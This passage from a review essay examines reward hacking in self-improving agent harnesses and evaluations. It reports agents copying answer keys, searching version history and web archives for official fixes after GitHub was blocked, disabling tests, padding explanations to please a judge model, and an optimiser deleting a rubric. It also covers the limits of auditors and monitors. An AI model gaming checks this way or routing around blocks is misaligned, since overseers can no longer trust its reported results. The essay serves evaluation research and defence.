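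This was a poor test of whether inspection can help. Three settings reached exactly 2.63599, so there was probably little room left for improvement. The filter would also miss a hack that reported a plausible score, so some of the "valid" results without inspection could be false. On this problem, though, a one-line rule would have removed the impossible scores that inspection kept out.

The flag rates are also uncertain, because Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how often the inspector was wrong. The inspector was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which found no hacks among its own proposals. Its runs without inspection also produced no impossible scores, so it probably committed few blatant hacks, but as inspector it may have missed subtler ones.

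This kind of gate also gives the proposer repeated chances to get past the auditor. If an auditor catches 84.2% of tampered edits, as Opus 5 did in the localization test, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five such edits gets through is 1 − 0.842⁵, or 58%.

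## Taking an accepted gain apart: overfitting, extra compute and real improvement

A change can pass a gate and an auditor even when its gain comes partly from overfitting or extra compute. Ding and colleagues designed Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA) to estimate how much of a finished loop's gain comes from each. It compares the scores of the original harness, the final harness and an altered copy of each.

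### How the attribution works

1. Score the original and final harnesses on the search tasks, and check whether the difference is statistically significant. The test is a paired bootstrap, which resamples the tasks many times to see how much the difference varies. If the gain is not significant, stop.
2. Compare how many model calls or tokens each harness uses per task. If the final harness uses more, give the original the same amount, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote.
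3. Search the final harness for shortcuts, and disable each with the smallest edit that works. Some shortcuts bypass the model, such as lookup tables and constant answers. Others exploit the way someone built the benchmark.
4. Score the two altered copies on the same tasks.

A language model does most of this work, and a person reviews the compute match and the disabled shortcuts. Let S_old and S_new be the scores of the original and final harnesses, S_scaled the score of the original with matched compute, and S_clean the score of the final harness with its shortcuts disabled. Then

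T = S_scaled − S_old (extra compute)

O = S_new − S_clean (overfitting)

G = S_clean − S_scaled (the remainder).

When the three are added, S_scaled and S_clean cancel, which leaves T + O + G = S_new − S_old, the whole gain.

Suppose the original harness solves 40% of the tasks, or 46% when given the same compute as the final harness. The final harness solves 70%, or 55% with its shortcuts disabled. Of the 30-point gain, extra compute (T) then accounts for 6 points (20%), overfitting (O) for 15 (50%) and real improvement (G) for 9 (30%). T measures only what extra compute does for the original harness, so if the final harness makes better use of the same compute, the additional benefit counts towards G.

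### Results on four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. The methods were Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code, SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which edits prompts, tools and memory. The gain was significant in 21 combinations. On average, 54% of it came from overfitting and 14% from extra compute, which leaves 32%. The table gives averages for each benchmark, calculated from the individual results.

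| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall average depends heavily on this mix of benchmarks, because ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would account for about 44% and compute for 22%.

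The recurring answer option that several loops wrote into their harnesses appeared in 21 of LiveMath's 35 search questions. It stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and it was the right answer every time. All three evolution methods found this pattern, which also held in the test set. One final agent correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this option, but only 22 of the 71 without it.

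CREATE rewards large and varied sets of answers, so more model calls raise the score. One evolved harness made 20 calls per question. In another setting, the original harness beat the evolved one when given the same compute.

### A perfect score without calling the model

In ALFWorld, an agent moves through a simulated house and does tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. With the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, Meta-Harness raised the success rate on the 50 search games from 0% to 100%. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and the final version never called the model. It matched the fixed wording of the tasks, looked up where each of 47 kinds of object was likely to be, and followed rules such as using the microwave to heat things. The proposer was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, which may have learned about the benchmark in training.

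This program also solved 93.3% of 120 held-out games, which included types of task absent from the search set, so it would have passed a hidden test drawn from ALFWorld. It barely overfitted in the usual statistical sense, since its score fell by less than 7 points on new games. Ding and colleagues still attribute the whole gain to overfitting, because the program relies on the simulator's fixed vocabulary and rules. The program is a real improvement for someone who only wants to win ALFWorld games, and it also saves compute, but its score is worthless as a measure of how well a model copes with unfamiliar surroundings.

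### Bounds, caps and human judgement

O is a lower bound on overfitting because the audit can remove only the shortcuts it finds and can separate from the rest of the harness. Any others remain in the cleaned copy, where they reduce O and increase G, so G is an upper bound on real improvement. G can also include luck from picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the significance test doesn't account for the candidates that lost. In two SWE-bench settings, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting or extra compute, so G was 100%, yet the final harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

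These bounds hold only if the altered copies are fair comparisons. If the audit disables a useful rule along with a shortcut, O comes out too high. If the original gets too much compute, T comes out too high and G too low. In one CREATE setting, for example, the original got three calls per question to match a final harness that averaged 2.46.

Ding and colleagues also cap the percentages. They limit O to between 0% and 100% of the gain, limit T to whatever share is left, and assign the rest to G. Uncapped shares of 80% overfitting, 40% compute and −20% remainder would therefore be reported as 80%, 20% and 0%. This would hide that the cleaned harness was worse than the original with equal compute, and would understate the effect of compute. Seven of the 21 settings have a reported remainder of exactly zero, so the caps may affect several of them.

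The human review also depends on judgement. One SWE-bench harness warned the agent when a fix added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more. Ding and colleagues attribute 23% of the gain to this rule and count it as overfitting. Another reviewer might consider the rule reasonable advice for fixing bugs, which would raise the remainder from 54% to 77%.

### Choosing the winner with a validation set

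A common safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks. Ding and colleagues tested this in the 16 Meta-Harness settings. The proposer saw each candidate's total validation score but no details of individual cases. Choosing by validation score instead of search score raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered it on CREATE. It helped in 10 settings and hurt in 6.

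In 14 of the 16 settings, the held-out gain was still smaller than the search-set gain of the harness with the best search score. This comparison is demanding because the best search score includes some luck. But the validation sets were small, with only 18 to 80 cases, and LiveMath's had the same faulty answer option as the search set, so it favoured harnesses that used the shortcut.

### The same budget spent on repeated attempts

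HDA equalizes the two harnesses' compute per task but does not count the compute used by the search that produced the final harness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether that compute would have been better used on the tasks themselves. They gave each method a budget of five attempts per task on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. For harness evolution they chose AHE. The original study, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), had evolved its harness on all 89 tasks of an earlier version of the benchmark.

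The table gives the average for three models. In the left column, the agents had no test results and had to judge their own work. In the right column, they could see whether each attempt passed, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
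| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

With test results, a single attempt with the evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, only 2.1 points more than with the original, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five tries. It is fairer to compare that 79.0% with the 82.0% for the best of five independent attempts, which is 3 points higher. Wang, Zhu and colleagues emphasize the larger gap between 69.7% and 82.0%, but that compares one try with the best of five.

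This comparison leaves out two disadvantages of repeated attempts, which use extra compute on every new task and require a reliable test to pick the right attempt. A better harness would keep its advantage with little or no extra compute, provided the improvement carries over to new tasks.

To test that, the researchers split the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. They evolved the harness on the training tasks and chose the version with the best validation score. On the test tasks, the score rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. When they doubled the budget for Opus 4.6, its score fell by 0.3 points instead of rising.

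This is weak evidence that evolution cannot help, because the test was small. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, each attempt counts for about 1.5 points, and the standard error of each difference could be as high as 8 points. The test could easily have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain the flat result as overfitting to the training tasks. Their description of the edits doesn't fit this very well, because the evolved harnesses mostly contained general rules, such as producing output early and checking it before finishing. The gain on a single attempt was also small when evolution and testing used the same tasks, so overfitting had added little. They also suggest that a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve, which seems a more likely explanation.

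The benefits were much larger in long games. Letting the agent rewrite its harness during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where agents must work out the rules for themselves. The agent wrote tools for comparing images and tracking the state of the game. But it adapted the harness to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that one improved harness works on new games.

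### Why some studies find gains that transfer

Four other studies found gains on tasks that the search never used. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolved a harness under rules that forbid task-specific edits. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) limited which edits the proposer could make and which scores the gate would accept. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built reminders that appear only in certain situations and ask the agent to recheck its work. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) had each model rewrite its own harness using tasks from five benchmarks at once.

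| Study and method | Tasks used for evolution | Tasks used for testing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues, AHE | 45 from Terminal-Bench | 34 others from Terminal-Bench | 0.0 |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, AHE | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | The other 450 | +3.1 |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, HarnessCompass | The same 50 | The same 450 | +8.8 |
| Xia, Han and colleagues, AHE | 120 legal tasks | Three other office-work benchmarks | −0.5 |
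| Xia, Han and colleagues, RRSI | The same 120 | The same three benchmarks | +4.0 |
| Xia, Wang and colleagues, TransHarness | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 113 from DeepSWE | +3.2 |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 from five benchmarks | Other tasks from the same five | +5.0 |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Luna | The same 300 | The same test tasks | −9.2 |

Part of the disagreement may be noise. AHE's results range from −0.5 to +3.1, and the Terminal-Bench test was too small to distinguish them. TransHarness's gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to +8.8.

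The starting harness matters too. Xu began with 49 lines of code that didn't limit the length of a command's output, so one long output could end a run. Truncating long outputs raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on BrowseComp-Plus, which tests how well agents find information, from 34% to 90%. That increase accounts for most of the model's average gain of 12.5 points on five benchmarks not used in the search. The average gain on the other four was only 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Fixing a basic defect is a real improvement, but most established harnesses already include such fixes. The starting harness can't be the whole explanation, since Wang, Zhu and colleagues also started with a single shell tool.

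A stronger starting agent also has more to lose. If it solves a share p of the tasks, and the new harness fixes a share r of its failures but breaks a share q of its successes, the change is

Δ = (1 − p)r − pq.

On DeepSWE, the original agent solved 73.2% of the tasks. TransHarness fixed about 49% of the failures and broke about 13% of the successes, for a net gain of about 3 points. At a starting score of 50%, the same rates would have produced a gain of about 18 points. In the same experiment, Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks it evolved on but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, where it broke more tasks than it fixed. Rerunning an unchanged agent also fixes and breaks some tasks by chance, so these rates overstate how many the harness itself fixed and broke.

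The choice of training tasks affects which other tasks a gain transfers to. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness evolved on three system-optimization tasks also helped on other system-optimization tasks, but showed no clear gain on unrelated ones. Using more training tasks may also help. TransHarness scored below its starting point when it evolved on 25 or 50 tasks, and above it with 75 or 100. The 45 training tasks in the Terminal-Bench study may have been too few.

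The rules for accepting changes probably explain some of the difference. In RRSI, a critic rejects benchmark-specific edits before scoring. A candidate must also score close to the best result so far, and any large increase in tokens needs a matching gain. Without these restrictions, the score on the legal tasks rose from 90.5 to 92.8, but the average on the three outside benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3. By itself, HarnessCompass's ban on task-specific edits raised the held-out score from 51.6% to 58.4%. But these rules may not work equally well everywhere. When Xia, Wang and colleagues tried RRSI on DeepSWE, it gained only 0.3 points.

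Xu used no score-based gate. Each round drew new tasks, which made it harder to overfit to particular cases, but nothing stopped a harmful change. GPT-5.6 Luna kept shortening the conversation history until its harness deleted users' requests, and its average score fell by 9.2 points. A simple comparison with the previous version would probably have caught this.

Extra compute may explain some of the transferred gains. RRSI's final harness used 55% more tokens per attempt than the original, and Xia, Han and colleagues did not give the original the same number of tokens. But the unrestricted version used even more tokens and gained only 0.6 points on the outside benchmarks, so tokens alone are unlikely to explain RRSI's 4.0-point gain. AIDE²'s gains on outside benchmarks are stronger evidence of real improvement, because Srikanth and colleagues gave every version the same budget for each task.

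## Reports from working systems

Some developers who run improvement loops or agent evaluations every day have published accounts of how their scores went wrong. These accounts rarely include control groups, but they describe failures that nobody staged and explain how people noticed them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is the most detailed report from working systems. It is based on several months of automatic prompt optimisation, in which one model rewrites another model's prompt. Nine of the ten test suites cover contracts and compliance, and the tenth covers code quality.

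### A deleted rubric that improved the score

In an early prototype, the loop was meant to bring a judge model's ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose without the expected ratings. The program that read this output handled the errors by silently entering a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.

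A constant rating of 3 can have a smaller average error than a working judge because 3 is near the middle of the scale. Suppose people rate four projects 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 1.25 on average and the constant by only 0.5, even though the constant gives good and bad code the same score. Wahi's original judge also did slightly worse than a constant 3 on this measure, and comparing it with that baseline at the start would have revealed the problem. Counting unreadable output as a failure would have stopped the promotion.

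### Answer keys in the workspace

In other early runs, the agents could browse files, and their workspaces contained saved results from previous evaluations. Some agents opened these files, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%. After Wahi deleted the saved results and removed the file tools, the score was 68.1%.

A mistake in the test suite exposed the copying. One case required the agent to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent that did not copy the answers could pass at most 46 of the 47 cases, or 97.9%.

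Wahi found the same pattern in five other suites. The copying runs scored 100% on all of them, and the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The smallest difference is weak evidence, because the 88.9% reflects one failure in nine cases, and repeat runs often differed by one case. The clean scores, which Wahi treats as true capability, may also be too low, because removing tools can hurt honest agents. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt included an instruction to open a reference file the agent could no longer reach.

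### Wording that pleased the judge

In the compliance suites, agents had to explain their decisions, and a judge model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge heavily weighted certain terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

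The score for explanations rose while the accuracy of the decisions stayed the same, which was the sign of reward hacking. An access log would have shown nothing unusual. Hidden cases would not have helped either if the same judge had scored them, because it would have rewarded the same preamble.

The size of the false gain is uncertain. The judge had also marked some correct explanations wrong when they lacked an expected phrase, so 23.1% was probably too low. The two rates may also cover different cases. No compliance suite has more than 19 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15 cases. Unless Wahi combined several suites, the number of scored cases changed between the two measurements.

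### PROCTOR's five safeguards

Wahi's current system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four roles. A critic explains why cases failed, an optimiser drafts a change to the prompt, and a reviewer called the Teacher judges the draft. Only the orchestrator, the fourth role, can run tests or edit the prompt. The system has five safeguards.

1. The agents under test run in sandboxes without saved results or answer keys.
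2. The critic, optimiser and Teacher have no tools, cannot see any files, and start each iteration with no memory of earlier ones.
3. Fixed rules check every draft before the Teacher sees it. They reject a draft that adds more than one example, makes too many edits, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the required output format.
4. In suites of at least 20 cases, the orchestrator sets some cases aside at the start. The other roles never see them, and the orchestrator reads only the total score.
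5. Suites include a case that no honest agent can pass, which turns the accident with the full stop into a deliberate check.

If a fixed rule rejects a draft, the Teacher cannot overrule the rejection. If the draft passes the rules and the Teacher approves it, the orchestrator applies it, reruns the training cases, and keeps the change only if their pass rate has not fallen. The held-out score can trigger a warning about overfitting, but it is not used to decide which changes to keep. A change that only fits the training cases can therefore survive unless the Teacher recognizes it.

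Reviewing drafts adds almost nothing to the loop's token use. In the one run with full records, the critic, optimiser and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens in total, compared with about 45 million for testing the agent.

The roles that write changes should not see the result of any impossible task, so the unpassable case should not be among the training cases. Wahi uses a perfect score to trigger an audit, but a pass on the unpassable case is a better trigger, because an agent that copies only some of the answers can pass that case and still score below 100%.

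### Thirteen rejections

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The score fell after the change | 6 | One change cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| The draft told the agent to use tools | 3 | It instructed the agent to read files or run commands |
| The draft added too many examples | 2 | The optimiser's instructions allowed three examples, but the rule allowed one |
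| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | This was the deleted rubric |
| The agent passed an unpassable case | 1 | It had copied a saved answer |

Wahi overstates the checks' record by describing each of these as a bad promotion that they prevented. The gate promoted the prompt with the deleted rubric, and a person found it later. The copied answer also appears to come from the early runs, before the sandbox existed. The two rejections for extra examples came from contradictory instructions. That leaves three drafts that asked for forbidden tools and six ordinary regressions, which any comparison with the previous prompt would have caught.

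The Teacher had approved all six regressions, which shows why a model's approval should not be final. The Teacher's error rate can't be calculated, because Wahi does not report how many drafts it approved or how many harmful ones it stopped.

Several weaknesses remain. The optimiser can revise a rejected draft up to three times with access to the Teacher's objections, so it may learn what this Teacher will accept. The rule against tool use covers only the phrasings on its list. Three of the eleven failure types Wahi catalogued have no mechanical remedy. In one case, a judge failed an agent because it reported an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

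Wrong labels are another danger. A data-import bug marked some defective contracts as acceptable, so an agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Held-out cases would not reveal this damage if their labels came through the same import.

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric, but four rounds produced no lasting gain. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 23 to 28 of 54 projects (42.6% to 51.9%). Agreement had been 25 at the start, so the net gain was only three projects. A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the projects.

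These results all come from one author's account of a private system, with one family of models and one run per result. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases. The best evidence that PROCTOR's gains generalize comes from its largest suite, where the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases.

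### Poolside's sudden jump

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found that a training run for its Laguna M.1 model had gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they suspected a hack because other benchmarks showed no similar jump. Although Poolside was training the model rather than rewriting a harness, its training also reinforced whatever scored well.

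The first cause, which was easy to find, was that the agent had searched the projects' later version history for the official fixes. Cursor and Amazon closed the same leak. Poolside removed that history and found the same flaw in several related benchmarks.

Reading more runs uncovered other routes to the answers. Agents tried to download the projects from GitHub, where most of them are hosted. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the benchmark's setup and scoring needed it, and agents had legitimate reasons to read the code of other projects. When Poolside blocked it, agents turned to web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, though not every attempt succeeded.

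Cursor's audit suggests that repairing the version history alone would not stop agents from finding most of the known fixes they look up. Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found the known fix on the web in 57% of its 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro, and in the version history in 9%.

Poolside's patches to the benchmarks could not block every way of cheating, because some tasks need the internet. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to download a video, and a GPT-5.4 agent used its web access to search for a published solution. It was also sometimes unclear what counted as cheating. In a graphics task, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and took inspiration from it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this outright cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

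Poolside added a sentence to the prompt banning copied solutions, which reduced the hacking but did not end it. The team also built judge models to detect the hacks it already knew about, and kept reading samples of runs to find new ones. The Terminal-Bench team, which also names solutions found online as the most common loophole, plans to run an agent judge on every successful attempt submitted to its leaderboard.

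Abadji, Abdin and colleagues (2026), in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, later reported that Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. They checked the final runs with a judge model and manual review and found no significant hacking. The final model may differ from the version that made the jump, so the drop from 64% does not measure the earlier hacking. The judge model looked for specific known strategies, so it could have missed a new one.

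### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models rewrite a program and the user's evaluator scores each version. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the verifier instead of solving the problem. For example, a verifier that tests a condition only at selected points can accept a construction that violates the condition between them.

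Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends five checks for users who write such evaluators.

- Reject programs that use certain functions for reaching the operating system, inspecting other code or running new code.
- Confirm that nothing outside the editable part of the program has changed.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Suspect stored answers if an evaluation finishes within microseconds.
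- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model cannot see.

These checks catch different hacks. A program that returns a stored answer will pass the repeat test, but its speed may reveal the hack. A program that relies on lucky random numbers will usually fail the repeat test, but so will a legitimate randomized program unless the evaluator fixes the random seed. Google Cloud also advises users to test the winners on held-out data after the run. This can reveal a false gain, but only after the search has used its resources pursuing it. Google Cloud gives no figures for how many hacks the checks catch or how many legitimate programs they reject.

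Google Cloud gives inconsistent advice on scoring incorrect programs. Its *Quantify the optimization target* calls a strict correctness requirement the primary defence against gaming and recommends a failing score for any wrong program, however fast it is. Its *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four of five tests, because this gives the search more guidance.

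Partial credit can give an incorrect program a higher score than a correct one. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed plus the speedup. A correct program that runs at the original speed scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. A program that skips the hardest case, passes 80% of the tests and runs 1.5 times as fast scores 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. A developer can avoid this by giving partial credit for the tests but counting speed only when the program passes all of them.

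Google Cloud also warns against using a language model's ratings directly as the score, because they are slow, noisy and easy to hack. It suggests asking an expert to compare pairs of outputs, then fitting a fixed formula to the expert's choices. The formula gives consistent scores, but a long search can exploit its mistakes too, as Wahi's optimiser benefited from a fixed default rating.

### CAISI's search through old logs

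The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched for cheating in the logs of evaluations it had already run. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results, which they describe as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
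| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting a specified software flaw) | Crashed the server in another way | 4.8% |

The rates behind these averages differ greatly between models. CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five cases of disabled checks or test-specific code came from OpenAI's o4-mini, giving that model a rate of 1.0%. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it instead sent random data until the server stopped responding. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks could lower the 4.8% rate considerably.

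Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess an answer on Cybench at least once, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited SWE-bench's test files, which had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how several models read each log alongside a list of known cheats, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful cheat.

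CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for shortcuts, and became much more reliable when they could see the intended solution. An auditor of a self-improving agent usually has no intended solution to compare against, because nobody knows in advance what a good change to the harness looks like.

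CAISI also warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 0.2% of logs contain a cheat, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 logs.

As a result of the review, CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access and limits access in its cybersecurity evaluations to package installation and approved sites. It also rewrote unclear rules. For example, the CVE-Bench prompt now states that crashing the server without using the specified flaw counts as a failure. The clearer prompts reduced false alarms from the reviewing models.

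### Why the rates differ so much

CAISI found a 0.1% rate of reading later versions of the code, far below the 63% that Cursor's auditor found for Opus 4.8. Cursor tested a newer model on a different benchmark, and its figure covers only successful runs.

The rate can change a great deal depending on which attempts are counted. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents used leaked reference code in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Because an improvement loop builds on high-scoring attempts, the higher figure better indicates how much hacking would carry over into it.

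These accounts cover only the hacks that someone noticed. Wahi's team discovered copied answers through a faulty test case, and Poolside discovered them through an isolated jump in score. Both teams would probably have missed a hack that added two points to every benchmark. CAISI searched more systematically, but its reviewers worked mainly from lists of known cheats.

A developer can plant known hacks in the logs to estimate what share of hacks reviewers miss. If the reviewers find 15 of 20, they probably miss about a quarter of similar hacks. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of hack that nobody thought to plant.
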